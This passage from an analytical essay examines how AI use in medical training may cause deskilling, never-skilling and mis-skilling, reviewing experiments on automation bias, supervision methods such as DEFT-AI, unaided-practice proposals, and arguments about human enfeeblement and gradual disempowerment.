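The 17-point gap in the first experiment is an overestimate. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but someone in the AI group who was very poor at fractions could solve them by asking GPT-5. The exclusions removed 43 people from the control group and only six from the AI group. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the AI was available, and the gap was six points. The difference in how often the two groups skipped problems was then small enough to be due to chance.

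Results seem to have depended heavily on what people asked the AI for. In the second experiment, the 61% who said they had mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. Participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for answers may have been less interested from the start, although their scores on the first test were similar.

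Maier and colleagues partly avoided this problem by changing people's behaviour. Their 704 participants also practised fractions, and all but a control group had an LLM that gave guidance by default and a full answer on request. Between problems, some saw feedback on how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their skill. The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of success on a later test without AI (odds ratio 1.51, which would take someone from 50% correct to about 60%). Offering more points for solving problems with less help had no clear effect on either outcome. Since the feedback was assigned at random, it probably did improve learning, most likely because people asked for fewer answers. But it may also have made them try harder in the test.

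LLMs can evidently teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) reports an experiment in which 274 people practised mathematics with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's help and by about 2% with none, and the difference between ChatGPT and the human tutors was not statistically clear. Outperforming no help is a low bar, however, and a tutoring AI works only if the learner sticks with it. Maier and colleagues cite evidence that withholding answers can discourage weaker students, and that users get around such restrictions when an unrestricted AI is available, as it always is to a resident with an ordinary chatbot on her phone.

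### From fractions to residency

Liu and colleagues had people work on fractions for a quarter of an hour, which is very different from years of clinical training. They tested them immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts hours or days. The participants were adults who had mostly learned fractions long ago and were paid the same whether or not they tried. The experiments may therefore have measured a drop in effort rather than a failure to acquire a skill. The students in the Bastani trial were learning something new, so their result is better evidence for never-skilling.

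Residents might do better than these participants because they care about the work, they see similar cases many times, and a good supervisor asks why they chose a diagnosis. But a resident with twelve patients waiting has a stronger reason to accept the AI's answer and move on than someone with fifteen minutes to spare. A shortfall would also be harder to notice and slower to repair than with fractions, because illness scripts build up over hundreds of patients, while a person can look up and relearn the method for fractions in an evening.

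Longer studies of schoolchildren suggest that the harm lasts. Trattner describes a working paper by Strömberg and colleagues, who followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework marks rose but their closed-book exam marks fell, and they later did worse in entrance exams. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* used millions of records from a commercial learning platform, covering almost three years after ChatGPT's release. It found that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and the knowledge they gained from them. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so both results depend on how well the researchers ruled out other explanations.

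Not every experiment finds harm. In one by Karny and colleagues, which Trattner also cites, AI helped people with a series of linked decisions, and they did neither better nor worse once it was gone. Still, most experiments with answer-giving AI do find harm, which fits what teachers already believed about practice. A trainee who habitually takes the LLM's diagnosis before forming her own probably learns less from each case. Nobody has measured how much less, or whether thousands of cases would make up for it.

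### Wrong advice while the AI is on

Testing for mis-skilling requires a different experiment, in which the AI gives wrong advice and researchers check whether people retain the error. Most studies give the wrong advice but don't check whether the error persists. In the most striking of these, a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy also fell, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

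Experience gave better protection against false AI findings in a 2025 study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Without AI, inexperienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm on the same scans, they did so in only 7. Very experienced readers rated the scans as unremarkable in 19 readings both with and without the AI.

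Teaching doctors about AI does not seem to be enough to prevent this. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors trained in AI literacy were still misled by a model's wrong advice. All of them had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

These experiments demonstrate automation bias, not mis-skilling, because the doctors were using the AI when they made their mistakes. One case in the rheumatology trial shows how mis-skilling might begin. The patient was a 20-year-old woman who had been ill for four months, and 73.5% of the students correctly diagnosed rheumatoid arthritis before they consulted ChatGPT. It usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, which by definition starts in childhood, and 38.2% of the students then gave that as their main diagnosis. Two others asked ChatGPT about the age limit and kept their correct answer. Roemer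 and colleagues did not test whether the students who accepted ChatGPT's suggestion would make the same mistake with their next patient.

### Errors that outlast the AI

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, the psychologists Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether such errors persist. They asked volunteers to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue made up of dark and light cells. Depending on the version of the experiment, a sample was diseased if it had more dark cells than light, or the reverse. Everyone had to show that they could apply this rule. Some then classified 60 samples with an AI that was right on 50 and always wrong on one kind, in which the colours were split 40 to 60. Afterwards, the researchers removed the AI.

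People who had never used the AI misjudged 5% of this kind of sample. Those who had used it misjudged 35% while it was on and 18% after it was removed. The carry-over was stronger in a further experiment, where people misjudged 33% after the AI was removed, compared with 7% among people who had not yet used it. About 80% of the participants in that experiment had noticed that the AI made mistakes.

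This is close to what mis-skilling predicts, since people who knew the right rule worked with a faulty AI and then repeated its error. Vicente and Matute also consider a milder explanation, that people needed time to start looking carefully again. But careless looking alone would not explain how people classified new samples that were exactly half dark and half light. Those who had used the AI tended to classify these in the direction of its error, on 2.9 out of five samples against 2.2 for the others.

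The volunteers were not clinicians. They also took the test without AI straight after the assisted one, so Vicente and Matute's claim that the influence is long-term goes beyond their data. In a hospital, a biopsy or a supervisor may expose the mistake, though sometimes too late to help the patient.

A warning seems to help somewhat. In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students did the same task. After the AI was removed, those told beforehand that 20% of its advice was wrong misjudged 7% of the critical samples, compared with 19% for those told nothing, though this difference was not statistically clear. In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias did reduce the errors that persisted after the AI was removed. In a third, people who had the warning and the AI still made more errors than people who worked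 without the AI throughout. Knowing that an AI is fallible may not be enough, because the students who were told nothing guessed its error rate quite accurately and followed its advice anyway.

The closest evidence from working clinicians is a case study by Kwong and colleagues, which Vicente and Matute describe. Clinicians who repeatedly saw an AI model's predictions unintentionally changed how they made decisions, and Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had picked up the model's criteria. If so, doctors could presumably pick up a model's faults the same way, but a case study of one group cannot establish how often that happens or how long the faults would last.

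## Which skills to keep, how to protect them, and human enfeeblement

Doctors have given up skills before without obvious harm to patients. Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the technology had improved so much that they no longer needed to. Ochsner's *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, a guide for hospital doctors who teach, quotes the physician Bob Wachter, who admits he is no longer very good at hearing the murmur of a narrowed heart valve. An ultrasound scan shows the valve directly, so his patients probably lose little. Grover's *Neverskilling* adds the example of chemotherapy doses, which prescribing software now calculates and which few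 teachers would make every doctor work out by hand.

Chehade's story is one surgeon's recollection. Surgeons still sometimes have to switch from keyhole to open surgery, and when they do, the patient is safe only if someone in the hospital can perform open surgery. The example therefore supports letting most surgeons lose the skill, but not the whole profession.

Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026), in *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, argue more generally that AI will free doctors for harder problems, as calculators did for mathematicians. They think deskilling will be a legitimate concern only when AI does a medical task entirely by itself, which they consider far off. That is hard to reconcile with the Polish colonoscopy study, where the fall in detection, if real, happened with software that only drew boxes on a screen.

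### When AI does better alone

The case for letting doctors lose a skill is strongest where AI does the task better than they do. In a 2024 trial, 50 generalist doctors worked through written cases, half of them with GPT-4 and half with only their usual resources. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports median scores of 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The doctors who had GPT-4 must often have ignored its better answers or failed to get them from it.

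Brodeur and colleagues then tested OpenAI's o1-preview. On five written cases about how to manage a patient, its median score was 89%, compared with 34% for doctors with conventional resources. A more realistic experiment used the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. The related model o1 and two senior doctors proposed diagnoses at three points in each patient's visit, and two other doctors graded the answers without knowing which came from AI. The table gives the share of patients for whom o1 and each senior doctor found the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

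| Point in the visit | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Raja-Elie Abdulnour, the first author of the NEJM review, is also an author of this study, so his warning about lost skills is unlikely to come from a low opinion of AI.

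The study used only text, but a doctor at the bedside can see how ill a patient looks. Emergency doctors also spend much of their effort deciding which patients need treatment first and where to send them, rather than diagnosing them. On a separate set of teaching cases, o1-preview was not clearly better than doctors at listing the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that Adam Rodman, one of the senior authors, doubts that AI would have done so well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital. None of the team thinks the results justify replacing doctors.

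Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a newer system that appeared in *Science* in October 2026, has a larger lead. It uses a single model to play five doctors. One proposes diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, and the other two watch the costs and check the work. According to 凤凰网's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), a Chinese news report, it correctly diagnosed about 83% of 304 difficult NEJM cases, compared with about 36% for doctors who could look things up. One patient had repeated falls, bruises and bleeding gums. GPT-5 alone investigated nerve disease, but MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to the patient's earlier stomach surgery and diet without fruit, tested for vitamin C, and found scurvy.

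International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the test was a controlled simulation and the doctors were generalists. In practice, a generalist would refer many such patients to a specialist. Microsoft plans to try the system with real patients next.

Even with these limits, the results weaken the idea that a doctor makes AI safer just by being able to disagree with it. At triage in Boston, o1 was right for 51 of the 76 patients and the better doctor for 42. If that doctor had overruled o1 whenever they disagreed, the final answers would have been right for only 42. To do better than o1 alone, a doctor has to overrule it mostly when it is wrong, which takes either a sense of where it tends to fail or information it lacks.

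### Reasons to keep the skill

The simplest reason for doctors to keep a skill that AI can perform is that AI is sometimes unavailable. This matters most in emergencies, where a doctor has minutes to act, and in hospitals with unreliable connections. The reason is weaker elsewhere, because hospitals can pay for backup systems, as they do for electricity. A skill that doctors need on two nights a year may also not justify years of training.

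AI errors are a better reason to keep clinical skills. Sketchy (2026), a company that sells software for practising diagnosis, describes a randomised trial by Teng and colleagues in which medical students read AI explanations of short cases. Students given wrong explanations were less than half as accurate as those given none, while correct explanations brought no measurable gain. The students were about as confident either way. Abdulnour and colleagues cite another study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed an LLM's errors. These studies suggest that weak skills are a poor safeguard against AI errors, but they don't show how much skill would be enough. Even very experienced radiologists followed wrong AI suggestions about mammograms.

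Ke and colleagues reject the comparison with calculators. According to Sketchy's summary of their argument, earlier tools changed doctors' thinking without removing it, since someone still has to interpret a CT scan or relate a blood result to the patient. An LLM can go all the way from the symptoms to the treatment plan. This is a good reason to distrust the precedent, but it doesn't show that doctors must keep all of that reasoning. An optimist could agree that AI replaces more than a calculator did and welcome that.

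Health systems also risk giving up a skill too early. Tanner quotes Theo Zanos, head of health AI at the US hospital group Northwell Health, on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's prediction ten years ago that AI would soon displace radiologists. Hospitals are now short of radiologists. Hinton's prediction may still come true, but training specialists takes many years, and a health system that stopped too soon would need about as long to recover.

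The two sides agree more than one might expect. Oettl and colleagues would hand paperwork and routine tasks to AI, and have doctors keep complex procedures, empathy, ethical oversight and the ability to check AI. Grover would also keep clinical reasoning, because a doctor needs her own understanding of an illness to notice when a suggestion does not fit. He would let doctors rely on CADe in colonoscopy if they kept a minimum level of skill without it. Ochsner would protect the physical examination, history-taking and "management reasoning", or deciding what to do for the patient. Management reasoning is probably not safe from AI, given how far o1-preview outperformed doctors on the management cases, although those five written cases did not include a conversation with a frightened family.

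They disagree about whether a doctor can oversee reasoning that she could not do herself. An article by the AAMC, the association of US medical schools, quotes a prediction that doctors will matter less for the facts they know than for their ability to challenge and override AI. Checking an AI's diagnosis sometimes takes little diagnostic skill. For example, a vitamin C test confirms scurvy whether the doctor or the AI suggested it. But a doctor deciding whether to give blood thinners to a man with chest pain may have to judge the AI's answer before any test can show whether it is right, and it is difficult to see how she could do that without knowing how to reason through the possible causes herself.

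### One patient through DEFT-AI

Abdulnour and colleagues want supervisors to step in whenever a learner relies on an AI judgement she cannot trace. Their method is called DEFT-AI, which stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching, and a recommendation for AI use. *Educational Strategies for Supervision of AI Use*, a summary of the review, describes what the supervisor asks at each step.

Suppose a resident tells her supervisor that a 60-year-old man with sudden chest pain is having a heart attack, and that she wants to give him blood thinners. The supervisor, who has just seen her typing on her phone, first asks how she reached the diagnosis from the findings, what she asked the LLM, and whether its answer added to her own list of possible diagnoses or replaced it. She had no list, and her prompt left out that the pain was spreading to the man's back.

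Next he asks her for the evidence for and against a heart attack, and asks how she checked what the LLM told her. She says the equal pulses in both arms rule out a torn aorta. This is the false rule from the earlier example of mis-skilling, and he might never have learned that she believed it if he hadn't asked. He orders the CT scan before continuing the lesson.

He asks her what she missed before giving his own feedback. He then teaches her how the onset of the pain helps to distinguish the two conditions, and has her repeat the prompt with the back pain included to see whether the answer changes. Finally, he recommends that with any patient who might be in danger, she write down her own diagnoses before asking the LLM what she has left out.

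Abdulnour and colleagues call this working as a "centaur", where the doctor divides the task with AI and relies on her own judgement for the critical decisions. A "cyborg" uses AI throughout a task, going back and forth with it to refine its output. They recommend the centaur style for risky or uncertain work and the cyborg style for well-defined, low-risk work. Ochsner's example of the cyborg style is an AI scribe that drafts the note during the interview, though Ochsner complains in the same guide that scribes have removed the thinking trainees once had to do to write a note.

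OnlineMedEd's *Deskilling, Never-Skilling, Mis-Skilling* likewise recommends that trainees make their own list of diagnoses before consulting AI. In another article, OnlineMedEd describes research in which both centaurs and cyborgs produced persuasive work, but only centaurs were reliably accurate. If more careful people tend to adopt the centaur style anyway, this finding is weak evidence for teaching it.

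Thinking before consulting AI may also be worse for the current patient. Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Rodman's team had some doctors read the AI's opinion before analysing a case, while others gave it their working diagnosis and asked for a second opinion. Both groups were more accurate than doctors alone, but those who read the AI's opinion first were faster and better at proposing next steps. When the AI gave the second opinion, it often anchored on the doctor's diagnosis despite an instruction to ignore it. A resident could probably avoid some of this anchoring by writing her diagnosis down and keeping it out of the prompt.

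DEFT-AI takes supervisors' time. Ochsner reduces it to three questions (what did you ask, how did you verify the answer, and how did it change your thinking) and allows three minutes for each patient, or 36 minutes on a round of twelve. DEFT-AI also depends on trainees admitting that they used AI, and their supervisors may know less about AI than they do. UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* and *Teaching Fellows About AI* (2026), from the US allergy specialists' association AAAAI, already teach the method, but this doesn't show that it works. The nearest evidence is indirect and mixed. Feedback about off-loading improved people's later unaided work on fractions, but doctors trained in AI literacy still followed wrong advice.

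### Holding AI back and switching it off

Ke and colleagues would also introduce AI to trainees in three phases, which Developments Today describes. Students would first show that they can reason without AI, then learn when to trust it and how to test its answers, and only then use it in supervised clinical training. To complete the second phase, according to Sketchy, they would have to find, explain and correct errors planted in AI-generated reasoning. The University of Cincinnati, by contrast, brings AI in from the first year. Cottingham reports that when students there handed in reflective essays written by ChatGPT, associate dean Laurah Turner gave them an AI coach to guide their reflection rather than banning AI.

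Nobody has compared the two approaches directly. Ke and colleagues rely on learning theory and on warning signs from outside medicine, and they call for more research before schools settle their policies. In the experiments with school mathematics, hints did far less harm than full answers, so the kind of help may matter as much as the timing. Greengrass also points out that a doctor's expertise is uneven. A resident who has passed the first phase may reason well about chest pain and still have no illness script for a rare fever, so a single pass mark would not protect her there.

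Enforcement is harder still. Sketchy cites a survey of 300 undergraduates in the health professions, all of whom used AI chatbots. A school can keep AI out of examinations but can hardly stop students from using it at home, so in practice the first phase would be a rule about assessment. That makes it less of a burden than it sounds. Patients would lose no help, because the supervisor can still consult the AI. The main drawbacks are that it takes up examiners' time and that students start later in learning to use a tool they will work with for decades.

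*Flight rules for clinical AI* (Ong, Merle and colleagues, 2026) proposes that qualified doctors regularly practise without AI, modelled on how pilots practise. Airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand on routine flights when the weather is good and the workload is low, and the European Union requires 48 hours of simulator training every three years. Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals set a minimum number of unaided cases, switch AI off without warning to see how doctors cope, and run simulations in which the AI is wrong. Scores on the unaided cases would show whether a doctor's skill was declining, which few hospitals currently measure.

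The comparison with aviation has limits, some of which Ong and colleagues acknowledge. Patients vary more than aircraft do, and an automatic landing system has stated limits on wind and weather, whereas an LLM may give a confident answer about a case it cannot handle. Practice has also not always stopped pilots from relying too much on automation. In 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214 crashed after its pilots relied on an automatic throttle they had set wrongly and the aircraft became too slow to stay in the air.

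Alternating between AI and unaided work may not be enough to preserve skills. The Polish endoscopists did both, and their unaided detection still fell, though detection held up at the Japanese centre that also mixed the two. Unaided practice on real patients can also mean missed adenomas. In the pooled trials, doctors found an adenoma in eight more patients per 100 when CADe was on. If that holds in routine care, a doctor who did 100 of her 1,000 colonoscopies without CADe would miss adenomas in about eight more patients than if she had always used it. Practising on simulators and recorded videos avoids this risk. With X-rays, a doctor can commit to her own reading before seeing the AI's answer, which takes longer, but the patient can still benefit from the AI.

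### From a weaker profession to human enfeeblement

The worry about doctors resembles an older one about humanity. Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), list enfeeblement among the ways AI could lead to catastrophe. As people delegate a growing number of important functions to machines, know-how could erode until humanity depends on machines completely and can no longer govern itself. They expect competition to drive this. Organisations hand over control to keep up with rivals, people who lose their work to AI struggle to return to it, and others see little reason to learn the skills. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which they wrote with Thomas Woodside, accordingly treats enfeeblement as one of the dangers of an AI race.

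*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes a related argument that depends less on the loss of skills. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people's work and cooperation. If AI supplies these instead, people could lose influence without losing any skills. By the same reasoning, doctors might keep all their skills and still lose their say over how hospitals treat patients.

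All three papers appeared before the Polish colonoscopy study, so none of them relies on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large group of experts, cites the study in its discussion of human autonomy. But the cause of the fall in detection is so uncertain that the study is weak evidence for such a large worry.

Enfeeblement would require a large part of the profession, not just those doctors, to lose the same skill or never acquire it. Abdulnour et al. and Ke et al. warn that this could happen to trainees. It might not happen if practice without AI builds and preserves the skill, or if enough specialists keep it for everyone else, as some surgeons still do with open surgery.

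*Deskilling dilemma* warns that deskilling may erode hospitals' collective expertise and their capacity to train. For example, DEFT-AI would not help if the supervisor herself believed the false rule about pulses, because she would agree with the mistake. Deskilling might not erode the capacity to train if AI itself teaches well, as it did in the experiment that compared ChatGPT's help with that of human tutors, or if schools preserve good cases and simulations from which a later generation can relearn the skill.

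The inference from these warnings that such a profession could no longer check its tools is only partly convincing. Hospitals can compare an AI's diagnoses with biopsies, later scans and deaths without needing a doctor who could have made the diagnoses herself. But Brodeur and colleagues needed doctors to grade o1's answers. Where no test can settle whether an answer is right, somebody has to judge it, and if another AI is the judge, errors that both systems share could go unnoticed.

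The step from medicine to humanity is also an inference, and the largest one. Many professions would have to lose know-how at about the same time, and the loss would have to be hard to reverse. Medicine has some protection, because licensing bodies can require exams taken without AI, and Ong and colleagues cite a multinational survey in which patients preferred doctors to lead when AI was involved in their care. The competitive pressure that Hendrycks and Mazeika describe would still apply, since a hospital that gives its doctors time to practise without AI will treat fewer patients than one that doesn't. Aviation dealt with a similar problem by making simulator hours compulsory, so that no airline could save money by skipping them.
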